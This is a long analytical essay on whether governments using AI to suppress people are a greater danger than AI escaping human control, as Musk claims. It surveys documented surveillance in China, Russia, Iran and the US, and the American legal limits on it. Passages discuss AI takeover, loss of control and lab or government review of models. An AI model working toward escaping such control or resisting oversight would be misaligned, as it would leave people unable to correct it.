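Musk's lower estimate in 2024 was a 10 per cent chance that AI would end humanity. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 820 million lives. If China were certain to use AI to suppress all of its 1.4 billion people, living under such a government would have to be about 59 per cent as bad as dying for that to be the greater danger. If half of the world's population were certain to live under one, the figure would fall to 20 per cent, which some people might accept. Counting the generations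 who would never be born after an extinction would raise it again. This rough calculation cannot settle the matter, because Musk's 10 per cent was a guess. But it suggests that, although the order of events explains why someone might worry about governments first, a further argument is needed to show why they should worry about governments most.

One possible argument for Musk's claim is that whoever controls the most capable AI just before people lose control of it may have the last chance to choose its values. A tyrant would choose badly, which would make a bad government dangerous long after it had lost power. This argument is reasonable, but Musk did not make it, and it applies equally to a bad company.

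The two beliefs are also compatible if Musk meant misuse when he spoke of AI "going wrong". Patel had just asked him what companies should let governments do with their models, which is a question about misuse, and the only example Musk gave was suppression. He had made a similar point ten years earlier in a clip from Werner Herzog's film *Lo and Behold*, described by Fortune (2016). He said the biggest risk was that AI would "follow the will of people that establish its utility function", meaning the people who set its goals, rather than develop a will of its own. But he added that this could end badly even if those people had good intentions, which sounds more like a badly chosen goal than tyranny. And in the first hour of the February interview, he used "go wrong" for an AI that goes insane and does terrible things. Patel's question supports the misuse reading, but Musk uses the words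 too loosely to confirm it.

Musk might also have meant that government is the biggest danger people can still do something about, though he never said he was ranking dangers by how easy they are to prevent. He thinks nobody can keep control of a vastly superior intelligence, whereas a constitution can limit a government, so it would make sense to worry most about government. But he also thinks people can do something about AI by trying to give it good values, and he runs a company that says it is doing so.

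Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares whom Mowshowitz quotes, rejects the idea that loss of control is inevitable. He argues that people can ask their representatives for an international ban on superintelligent AI, and he sees no better option, though he admits that a ban isn't the default outcome. The fear of AI and the fear of government conflict most directly here, because a ban would need states that could inspect data centres, limit the sale of chips and use force against anyone who refused to comply. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to have these powers because they think the alternative is extinction. Someone who agreed with Musk that government is the greatest danger would have a strong reason to oppose granting them. A treaty could reduce this conflict, though not remove it, by confining inspectors to large data centres and giving them no access to anybody's messages.

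A simpler explanation fits the transcript better than any of these. Musk expects AI to take over, but he doesn't count that as AI going wrong, provided that it has good values and people are included in the future it brings about. If so, he isn't contradicting himself. A government could spoil a future he otherwise expects to be good by using robots to suppress people. It could also do so by stopping AI development, and he had just raised the fear that a government "might stamp out our progress in AI and robotics". He told Patel that America has to last long enough to get AI and robots to the point where "we can ensure that the future is good".

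This explanation makes Musk's position consistent, but his ranking of government above AI as a danger then depends on the theory that a curious AI will want to keep people, which Patel and Mowshowitz had good reasons to doubt. Someone unconvinced by that theory can accept everything Musk said about states and still think AI is the greater danger.

### What he has said since February

Musk has talked about AI and control many times since the interview. The published accounts of those conversations don't show him repeating or retracting his claim that government is the biggest danger.

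According to press reports, Musk warned about Google and Microsoft when he testified in the OpenAI trial that spring. He was suing a company, so his testimony is weak evidence of how he would have ranked governments.

In July Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, asked Musk if he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years' time (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026, partial machine transcript). He replied that it was unlikely they would be, and that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of people. She asked twice about his earlier estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The summary published with the transcript says he stands by it, but in the exchange he avoided giving a number. He said the risk was "not zero", and then that "it really is all about the journey" because the universe will end in heat death anyway.

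In 2023 Musk signed a letter asking every AI laboratory to pause. But in an interview recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, he said that if a stop button existed, "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought AI would most likely bring abundance for all. He admitted that he had unintentionally sped up AI by founding OpenAI to counter Google. According to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), he concluded that a person could be sad about the acceleration "or join the club".

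In that interview, Musk proposed that rival labs review one another's models, and that governments act only if a developer ignored a problem that a rival had reported. The leading companies would hold a call every few weeks and give each other a week or two with new models before release. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* explains that he was building on an idea from Demis Hassabis, who wants the American government to set up a body through which the industry would test its own models. Musk wanted to include Chinese labs and have the companies report risks to both the American and Chinese governments.

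Musk wanted to keep officials out of the reviews because they lack the technical knowledge to judge a model, not because they might use it to oppress anyone. Sending Beijing a list of what the most powerful models can do would make little sense if he still thought government was the biggest danger. The proposal also has the weakness that competitors, who know enough to find real faults, gain from delaying each other's releases or agreeing to overlook each other's problems. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that xAI did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where several of its rivals already share information about threats.

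Minton Beddoes also asked Musk about his own power, which includes more than 80 per cent of the votes at SpaceX. Part of his answer was that AI will eventually control almost everything. This is a surprising defence, because if superintelligence makes it unimportant who controls SpaceX, it should also make it unimportant who controls the Pentagon.

In August, SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes software for programming with AI, for $60 billion. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report by The Information that Musk told Cursor's staff AI will inevitably become impossible to control, and that SpaceX therefore has to build it before anyone else. Landymore thinks this makes no sense, and compares it to building the biggest bomb because nuclear war is coming anyway. A sensible version of the argument is that if nobody can control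 a superintelligence later, the values its makers give it at the start matter enormously, and Musk trusts his own company more than the others. But that works only if the first system stays ahead and keeps its original values, and if xAI is better than its rivals at instilling them, which seems doubtful given Grok's record in 2025.

He gave Isaacson a milder form of the same reasoning in October. According to 虎嗅网, he said that AI still threatened human survival, but that no individual could stop a worldwide race and taking part might at least let him correct mistakes. He also worried that a superintelligence might learn hostility from stories in which intelligent machines destroy humanity, and he wanted people to write more hopeful ones. If models do pick up expectations from their training text, such stories might help a little, but they would be a weak safeguard.

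Musk's interview with the podcaster Tim Pool came out late on 6 December. According to a Chinese summary of its main points, 金融界's *马斯克抛出六大预言* (2026), he said that the technological singularity has already begun. He said that AI had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that people had failed to solve, and took this as a sign that superintelligence already exists. He expected billions of robots and AI far more intelligent than all of humanity combined within 10 to 15 years. When he discussed the state, he talked mostly about its debts. *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'* (Welch, 2026) quotes him as saying that such robots are the only way for the country to avoid bankruptcy.

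Novak (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Says 'Maybe Monarchy's Actually Underrated'* that Musk also told Pool his bias was still towards democracy but that "a really super confident king" would be the best system. The next day he wrote on X that he wished America were an oligarchy, which he thought would be better than rule by bureaucracy. Musk may have been half joking, and he has disliked bureaucrats for years. But in February the only protection he offered against a government with robots was the "crosschecks" between its branches, which a king ruling alone would not have. He did admit to Pool that "it depends on the monarch, I suppose", and that is true of any ruler with a robot army whom nobody can remove.

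## How governments have used AI against their own populations

Musk warned that a government could use AI and robots to suppress its population. No ruler has a robot army yet, and governments have so far mostly used cameras, databases and phones. The evidence on their use is hard to interpret. A police force may buy facial recognition to find murderers, and a dictator who buys it may have crushed every earlier protest without it. Good evidence would show that a government aimed the technology at dissent and that this reduced dissent. The study that comes closest to showing both is about China.

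### What Chinese police buy after a protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) draws on almost 3 million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. It identifies 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition and about 28,000 contracts in which the police or other security bodies bought from one of them. Only 1,095 of the companies had won such a contract. To measure unrest, the paper uses a database of events extracted from news reports, which lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

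They then compared each prefecture, roughly a city and its surroundings, with itself over time. When a prefecture had more unrest than usual in one quarter, its police bought more facial recognition in the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something normally varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

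This could be a coincidence, since a city in upheaval might have more protests and also buy more technology. To rule that out, the economists used the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can determine which cities have protests on a given day, but it gives the police no reason to buy software. An algorithm picked the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Beraja and colleagues then looked only at the part of the unrest that these combinations explained. Purchases rose after that unrest too, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Weather could still bias the result if it affected purchases in some other way, for example by damaging the local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue made almost no difference.

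To test whether the purchases reduced protests, the economists examined whether weather that favours protests was less likely to lead to them where the police already had a lot of facial recognition. Simply comparing places would have been misleading, because those with the most unrest buy the most facial recognition. They found that such weather still led to protests, but less often. One standard deviation more of accumulated AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI together with cameras cut it by at least half. Cameras alone made no measurable difference. Neither did AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought, so the result is unlikely to arise simply because cities with modern, competent governments have fewer protests.

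The evidence that AI reduces unrest is much weaker than the evidence that unrest makes police buy AI. With all the study's controls included, the estimated reduction in the weather's effect on unrest has a margin of error running from about 2 per cent to about 54 per cent. The unrest figures also come from news reports, so if police kept protests out of the news, they would seem to have prevented them. Such censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably don't treat alike.

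Local police forces hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This smaller result bears directly on the argument that machines can replace people who might refuse orders. Such a force still needs some patrol officers to make arrests, but it depends on fewer people.

The study also found that repression, in turn, boosted AI development. Companies that won their first security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. China's security agencies thus helped pay for progress in AI, which Musk had worried an oppressive state might stamp out.

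Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Their data end before chatbots became widespread and before November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities protested against COVID lockdowns despite extensive camera surveillance. The New York Times reported that police later traced some protesters using facial recognition and phone data. But the government dropped most of its COVID restrictions within weeks of the protests.

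*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. It found no such bias in purchases of American AI. The ​buyers' institutions also tended to get worse around the time they bought Chinese AI, but this correlation doesn't show that the AI was the cause, because a leader already planning a crackdown would have a good reason to buy the equipment first. Their earlier study of China compares places inside one repressive state, so it can show that AI makes such a state better at repression, but not that AI makes a free country repressive.

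### The police platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, the far-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records about residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained and reverse-engineered the app that connects officers to the platform. Its *China's Big Brother App* (2019) describes the data it found, which ranged from people's blood type and height to their electricity use and the parcels they received. Laurie Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the authorities were most interested in 36 "person types".

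Much of the behaviour for which police in Xinjiang detained people was legal, such as buying a new SIM card or growing a beard. Up to 1 million people were in "political education" camps when Human Rights Watch published its findings. According to an internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and held another 706 as criminal suspects, together about two thirds of those flagged.

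This is the clearest case of a government using a computer system to choose whom to lock up, but it isn't clear how much of the system was AI. A database and a rule can produce a list of people who use too much electricity without any machine learning. Human Rights Watch first said the app used facial recognition from the Chinese company Megvii, but later corrected this because it had no evidence that Megvii's technology was in the app, as Good Morning America (2019) noted.

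The system also needed an enormous number of people to knock on doors and guard the camps, even though the computer saved officials the work of deciding whom to suspect. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted advertisements for about 100,000 security jobs in Xinjiang in the year from August 2016, and the government sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of Muslim families. This hiring was for the harshest campaign in the country, and police elsewhere in China hired less after buying AI.

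China said in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", though many Uyghurs are now serving long prison sentences. The UN's human rights office found in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. Independent investigators cannot work freely in Xinjiang, so most of the public evidence about how the platform works dates from 2017 to 2020. As of 2026, outsiders don't know what newer AI has added to the platform.

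### Moscow's metro

The role of facial recognition is more certain in Moscow. In 2017 the city announced a network of 160,000 cameras, more than 3,000 of them connected to facial recognition. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that the cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, mostly in 2021 (quoted in beSpacific's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*).

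In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian police began using the facial recognition system to stop people before they could protest. Andrey Chernyshov, a 51-year-old bank employee, had stood alone by a fountain with an anti-war poster. A little over a week later, officers stopped him in the metro on his way to a protest and told him the cameras had flagged him because of his activism, according to Dunya News' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*.

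The Russian human rights group OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022 in which police allegedly used facial recognition. A Reuters chart shows that 121 of them happened on three national days, when the authorities expected protests. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* reports that Reuters also interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one said officers had indicated that facial recognition was the reason.

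The officers making these stops did not always know the reason for them. IPI's *Russia* describes a journalist called Ivanov, whom police detained as soon as he entered the metro, although he had no criminal record and had not recently been to a protest. The police could tell him only that the system had flagged him. His news outlet later worked out that the system had recognised him from a photograph on the outlet's Telegram channel. The argument that rulers need willing helpers depends on the helpers knowing what they are helping with, and an officer who is only shown a face and told to stop that person has little reason to object.

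Preventive detentions were a small part of Russian repression. OVD-Info counted more than 19,000 detentions at anti-war protests in 2022, and most required only police officers and vans. But once the facial recognition cameras were in place, the government could easily put them to new uses. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) describes a protester whom the metro system flagged to the police, who then tried to hand him a draft letter.

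By October 2025 Moscow police were also using facial recognition against men who had challenged their conscription in court, according to a rights group quoted in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). Officers detained a 19-year-old in the metro and took him to a conscription centre, where they were reportedly holding around 20 others in the same position. The men had given the state their details by appealing, so they were not hiding from the draft.

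The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find and arrest a protester on the metro, as ARTICLE 19's *European Court of Human Rights* reports. Russia had already left the court's system by then, and the detentions continued. According to leaked documents described by VSquare, the Russian government set aside at least 11.2 billion roubles, about €111 million, for the camera system from 2024 to 2026. The head of NtechLab, which makes the facial recognition software, said in 2023 that it was working in 60 regions, up from five in 2021.

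### Iran's warning texts

NtechLab's software also reached Iran. Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026), in *Eyes of Iran*, used leaked contracts to trace its secret sale through front companies. The software could search recorded video for any of 100 million faces, more than Iran's population, in under three seconds. In 2020 one of the front companies paid about €80,000 for a licence with no time limit, a price that governments that are not rich can afford.

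The best-documented use of surveillance technology in Iran is to enforce the law that women must cover their hair. One fairly simple tool is an app called Nazer, which the police and approved members of the public use to report the place, time and number plate when they see a car with an unveiled woman in it. The system then texts the owner a warning that the police will impound the car if she ignores it, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). The UN investigators also found that the state had used drones to look for unveiled women in 2024, and had reportedly installed facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university.

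According to official Iranian figures cited by Amnesty International, in the two months to 14 June 2023 the police sent almost a million warning texts to women whom cameras had caught unveiled in their cars. The police also confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 women to the judiciary.

Many women stopped obeying the dress rules. By December 2025 the morality police had disappeared from the streets and the texts had stopped, according to DW's *Iranian women unveiled* (2025). However, the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) found that women in three provinces went on receiving texts during 2025 and that an official in Tehran had announced 80,000 volunteers to monitor dress. Even so, visitors to Tehran could see the change. An analyst quoted by Iran International said the authorities were "overwhelmed by the sheer numbers".

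The struggle over headscarves continued in 2026. In CP24's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026), a Tehran woman in her sixties says headscarves are "practically no longer a thing", although the authorities were closing cafes that served unveiled women. In September the authorities were still easing enforcement to keep the peace, according to Arab News' *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026).

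Iran is evidence that surveillance alone isn't enough to make people obey. The cameras made it easy to find a million women, but punishing them would have required police, courts and car pounds, and would have angered their families at a time when the government was weak. AI can't remove that political risk unless it also replaces the people whose support the government might lose.

The same government was willing to accept far worse consequences when it thought its survival was in danger. Protests over the economy began in December 2025 and spread to every province, and in January 2026 the security forces killed huge numbers of protesters. The government reported 3,117 dead, including members of its own forces. A human rights organisation quoted by the UN investigators put the death toll at more than 7,000, while Abdelilah and Métézeau cite early estimates of more than 30,000. The figures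 differ so much partly because the authorities had cut off the internet and phones.

Cameras seem to have mattered most after the protests. An activist quoted by CBS News said the authorities were going through footage from streets, shops and drones to trace protesters to their homes and workplaces. Nobody has shown that NtechLab's software did the matching. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian security researcher who examined the leaked documents, assumes it was in use but cannot verify it. AI may help explain how the authorities could find people who had got home safely, but it does little to explain why Iran's rulers were prepared to kill, since Iran executed thousands of political prisoners in 1988 with nothing more advanced than prison files.

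### Immigration enforcement in the United States

American immigration agents also match faces and combine databases, though journalists and courts can examine their actions much more freely. Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a stranger's face with about 200 million government photographs. The news site 404 Media obtained internal documents showing that people are not allowed to refuse a scan and that the government keeps the pictures, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

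Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told lawmakers that it treats the app's match as definitive and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate showing that someone is American. When Illinois and Chicago sued the government in January 2026, they said agents had made more than 100,000 scans in the field. In an Oregon case, the app gave two different names for the same woman.

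Another tool, which Palantir built for ICE, helps agents decide where to go. 404 Media reported in January 2026 that it puts possible targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how likely they are to live at a particular address. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, so people may be easier to deport because they once signed up for medical care.

People whom these tools identify may face arrest, detention and deportation. This can be frightening and sometimes mistaken, but a government can enforce immigration law without suppressing dissent. As with Moscow, the test is whether officials have used the tools against critics.

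There is some evidence that the US government has used AI this way, but it is weaker than the evidence from Moscow. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media posts for apparent support for Hamas. The government later arrested several students and scholars who had criticised Israel, and a federal judge ruled that September that its policy had violated their freedom of speech. But testimony in the case described analysts working through thousands of names, most of them from a private website. The trial therefore produced strong evidence that the government had suppressed speech, but little evidence that AI was responsible.

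A woman who had been following immigration agents in Minnesota in January 2026 said in a court declaration that one of them addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. Three days later, she said, the government cancelled her membership of a programme for faster airport screening. She could not prove that the two events were connected. If they were, this would be a milder version of what happened to Chernyshov, because she lost a travel privilege but was not detained.

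### DOGE and the monitoring of federal staff

The allegation most closely tied to Musk concerns government employees. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that DOGE was using AI to monitor staff communications. Reuters's sources said the monitoring was looking for language hostile to Trump or Musk, but Reuters could not confirm that it had begun. The EPA replied that it was looking at AI to make its work more efficient but was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE. That reply did not settle whether anyone was reading staff messages.

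Reuters then reported in May that DOGE staff had tried to access emails at the Department of Homeland Security and had told employees there to train AI to recognise disloyalty to Trump's agenda. The department denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular tool. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and neither established that a working system had flagged or punished anybody.

The reported monitoring covered only an agency's staff, and employers may generally read messages on their own systems. But if the reports are right, it would matter more than its scale suggests, because software that finds disloyal officials early makes it harder for them to restrain a government. It would also mean that a team under Musk tried to build part of what he would warn about nine months later.

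### What police and armies do with robots

Police use robots mostly for observation and for approaching bombs. Drones are by far the most common type. US Customs and Border Protection flew large Predator drones over Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids. New York tested a wheeled patrol robot, accompanied by a police officer, in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it within months. Chinese police have taken humanoid and ball-shaped robots on patrol, and in late 2025 the Chinese company UBTech won a contract to put humanoids at border crossings for tasks that include guiding travellers. So far this seems more like a demonstration of technology than a new way of controlling people.

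In a few cases, governments have used robots, drones or remote-controlled guns to apply force. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi, which is probably the clearest case of a government using drones against a crowd of its own citizens. In the occupied West Bank, Israel has installed remote-controlled guns that fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The Palestinians there live under Israeli military rule but are not Israeli citizens, so the case falls between domestic policing and war.

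In all these cases, a person controlled the weapon. A drone lets a few officers disperse a crowd from beyond the range of thrown stones, but those officers can still refuse orders. As of late 2026, no state appears to have replaced people with robots for crowd control.

In January 2026, Iran sent special police units, Revolutionary Guards, militia members and plainclothes agents into the streets. Witnesses told UN investigators that security forces fired shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. Enough of these men obeyed that the government did not need robots. Leipzig in 1989 supports the idea that rulers have to worry about soldiers who won't shoot, but Iran shows that this can offer people little protection when a regime has chosen its forces carefully. Robots would add most where a government cannot count on such men.

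Armies use AI much more freely against other countries than against their own people. Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours in the American and Israeli war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). This is poor evidence that either government would use AI to suppress people at home, because soldiers who will fire on a foreign army may refuse to fire on a crowd from their own town. A fully autonomous weapon built for the foreign war would fire on either one unless its designers had built in a restriction.

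## Whether law can limit what governments do with AI

Musk recommended limited government to Patel but didn't say which powers or uses of AI governments should give up. A written constitution isn't enough, since China's and Russia's both guarantee freedom of assembly, yet Moscow police stopped Chernyshov on his way to a protest. The United States also has courts that can overrule the police and a Congress that can refuse the president money, so if Musk's remedy works anywhere, it should work there.

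### When the police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant to search, and a judge should grant one only if they show good reason to expect evidence of a crime. If what they want to do doesn't count as a search, they can do it to anyone without a judge's approval, so the amendment's protection depends heavily on how courts define "search."

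In the 1970s, the Supreme Court decided that people who voluntarily give information to a business cannot expect it to stay private. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, the police could get bank records and lists of dialled numbers without a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) observes that a broad version of the doctrine would leave a vast amount of digital information unprotected, because customers share so much with technology companies.

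The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's mobile had connected to, and the Court held that obtaining them was a search. It reasoned that people don't really choose to share such records, because a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without a phone.

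The Supreme Court widened the exception in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had made Google identify phones within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime. The government argued that a couple of hours of location data was too little to count as a search, but six of nine justices disagreed. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that Justice Elena Kagan feared any minimum period would let officials watch a particular event, such as a political rally, without oversight. A government that wanted to suppress dissent would find that use of location data especially valuable.

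The justices did not decide whether a judge may issue a warrant that covers everyone near a crime. Winning at the Supreme Court may not help the person searched. Carpenter still lost his own case because the officers had acted in good faith, and Chatrie may lose for the same reason. Both rulings came about seven years after the searches. Google moved its location records onto users' own phones about a year before the second ruling, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. That change gave users stronger protection than the ruling did.

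### Buying the data instead

Carpenter and Chatrie both objected to records that the authorities had forced a company to hand over. Agencies can often buy similar records instead. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* traces how these records reach the market. Data brokers pay app developers to include code that reports a phone's location. Advertising exchanges also send the location to many bidders each time an app has space for an advert, and a bidder can keep the data even if it loses the auction. Brokers combine these records and sell them to customers that have included immigration and border agencies. The FBI has resumed buying location data, according to Tech Newsday's *FBI resumes buying Americans’ location data from brokers for investigations*.

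Agencies argue that buying data is not a search, because nobody is forced to hand anything over and private customers can buy the same data. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Resch quotes, compares this to police without a warrant paying a landlord $100 for a spare key. Resch found no court that had directly decided the question. *Chatrie* makes the agencies' position harder to defend, because the Court rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by switching on an ordinary phone service. But the police have always been free to buy anything on sale to the public, and a judge could reasonably think that the remedy is to regulate the sale.

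Congress could settle the matter by passing the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill that would require a warrant for these purchases, but it had not done so when Resch wrote. Amodei, quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), says that where AI-driven mass surveillance is legal, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI.

### A file on every resident

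Suppose a federal agency wanted a file on everyone in the United States, showing where they go, what they read and how they probably vote. It would need a judge for surprisingly little of the work:

| Step | Does a judge have to approve it? |
|---|---|
| Buy a year of phone locations from a broker | No, unless courts extend *Chatrie* to purchases |
| Name each phone's owner from where it spends the night | No, because address records are also for sale |
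| Buy browsing and shopping histories | No |
| Copy public social media posts | No |
| Add records from other agencies | Usually not, though prosecutors generally need a judge's order for tax returns in non-tax cases |
| Have a model infer religion, politics and friendships | No |
| Make a phone company hand over location records | Yes, except in emergencies |
| Make an email provider hand over messages | Yes, in practice |
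| Make an AI company hand over chatbot conversations | Probably, but courts have not settled what the Constitution requires |
| Enter a home to arrest someone | Yes, except in emergencies |

An agency could compile a detailed file on someone before a judge reviewed the case. If a model processed 100,000 tokens about each of 340 million people, the total would be 34 trillion tokens, which would cost $3.4 million at ten cents per million. The data would cost far more than the analysis. Some files would be wrong because phones change hands and people share homes, but the agency might not find out until it had acted on them.

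The Privacy Act of 1974 comes closest to forbidding such files. It bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech, religion and protest. But agencies may keep them if a statute authorises it or if the records fall within an authorised law enforcement activity. Agencies tend to read the law enforcement exception broadly, and people can't easily challenge a file they don't know exists.

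Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), thought the Pentagon was unlikely to want AI for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. He may be right about its intentions, but the restrictions are less reassuring. Just Security argues that when officials give assurances about mass surveillance, they assume that bought data doesn't count as surveillance. An agency using that definition could build every file in this example and truthfully say that it does not carry out mass domestic surveillance.

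### A surveillance law that lapsed

Besides buying data, agencies could use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American writes to a target, the agencies get that message too, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans' messages without a warrant. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* warns about running language models on the enormous quantity of Americans' messages that such programmes gather.

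Intelligence collection under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed on 12 June 2026, even though Congress's failure to renew it looks like the check Musk wanted. A special court had approved a year of collection in March, and the statute allows an approved year to finish after the law expires. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

As of early December, the administration wants Congress to restore the warrantless surveillance power, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, points out that the Democratic majority elected in November would probably reform the programme if Congress waited. Yet some senior Democrats, including Jim Himes and Mark Warner, also want to renew it before the new Congress (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic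 Spy Powers Before New Congress*). "Crosschecks" depend on legislators wanting to check the president, and many don't want to limit his surveillance powers, even when he belongs to the other party.

Rules have made some difference. The FBI ran 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 94 per cent, although the number rose between 2024 and 2025. Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for these searches into law in 2024, but most of the fall came before that, so the bureau's lawyers and managers probably deserve some of the credit. Search counts will reveal much less if an agent can ask a model to summarise everyone in the database who has criticised a policy, instead of typing in one name at a time.

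In a ruling unsealed in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that looking for an American's messages in the Section 702 collection is itself a search and generally requires a warrant, even though the government already has the messages. Other courts don't have to follow her. If other courts adopted her reasoning and applied it to data the government buys, an agency would need a judge's approval to analyze that data, which AI has made much easier to do.

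### Soldiers, police and robots

American law sets firmer limits on the use of soldiers. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce ordinary law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which gives a president wide discretion to send troops against a rebellion or serious unrest.

In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that troops President Trump had sent to Los Angeles had broken the Posse Comitatus Act, but most had left by then and an appeals court put the ruling on hold. In December, the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the National Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued. About a week later, he said he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. This is the best recent evidence for Musk's remedy, because a president gave way after judges ruled against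 him.

The Act would do less to stop robots, because it restricts the armed forces rather than machines. Immigration agents and city police are not part of the armed forces, and Congress separately allows the military to lend them equipment. A president who wanted robots to break up a demonstration could have the Department of Homeland Security buy them. The Fourth Amendment would still forbid excessive force, but lawyers usually argue excessive-force claims only after someone has been hurt.

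The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The directive doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, and "appropriate" may mean that a commander decides only when to switch one on.

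It is also a policy the executive branch wrote for itself, not a statute. The department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote, and Congress has asked only that they report any changes within 30 days. The policy does not apply to the police.

### What the government can do to AI companies

Officials also have power over the firms that make AI. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that presidents could make companies fill military orders before civilian ones. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could use the act to make a developer retrain a model or remove its safeguards, and no court has ruled on the question.

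In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to Mondaq, an earlier plan would have allowed 90 days, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement because no statute authorized it, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt.

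Officials soon got much of the same effect by other means. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to stop them from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users and restored them on 1 July. A company that can't reliably tell which of its users are foreign has few other ways to obey such an order.

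Two weeks after the withdrawal, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. The company said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for reviewing models in early August but has not published it. Altman told Axios that officials had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model under a voluntary process, "But we of course did it" (Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026)). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

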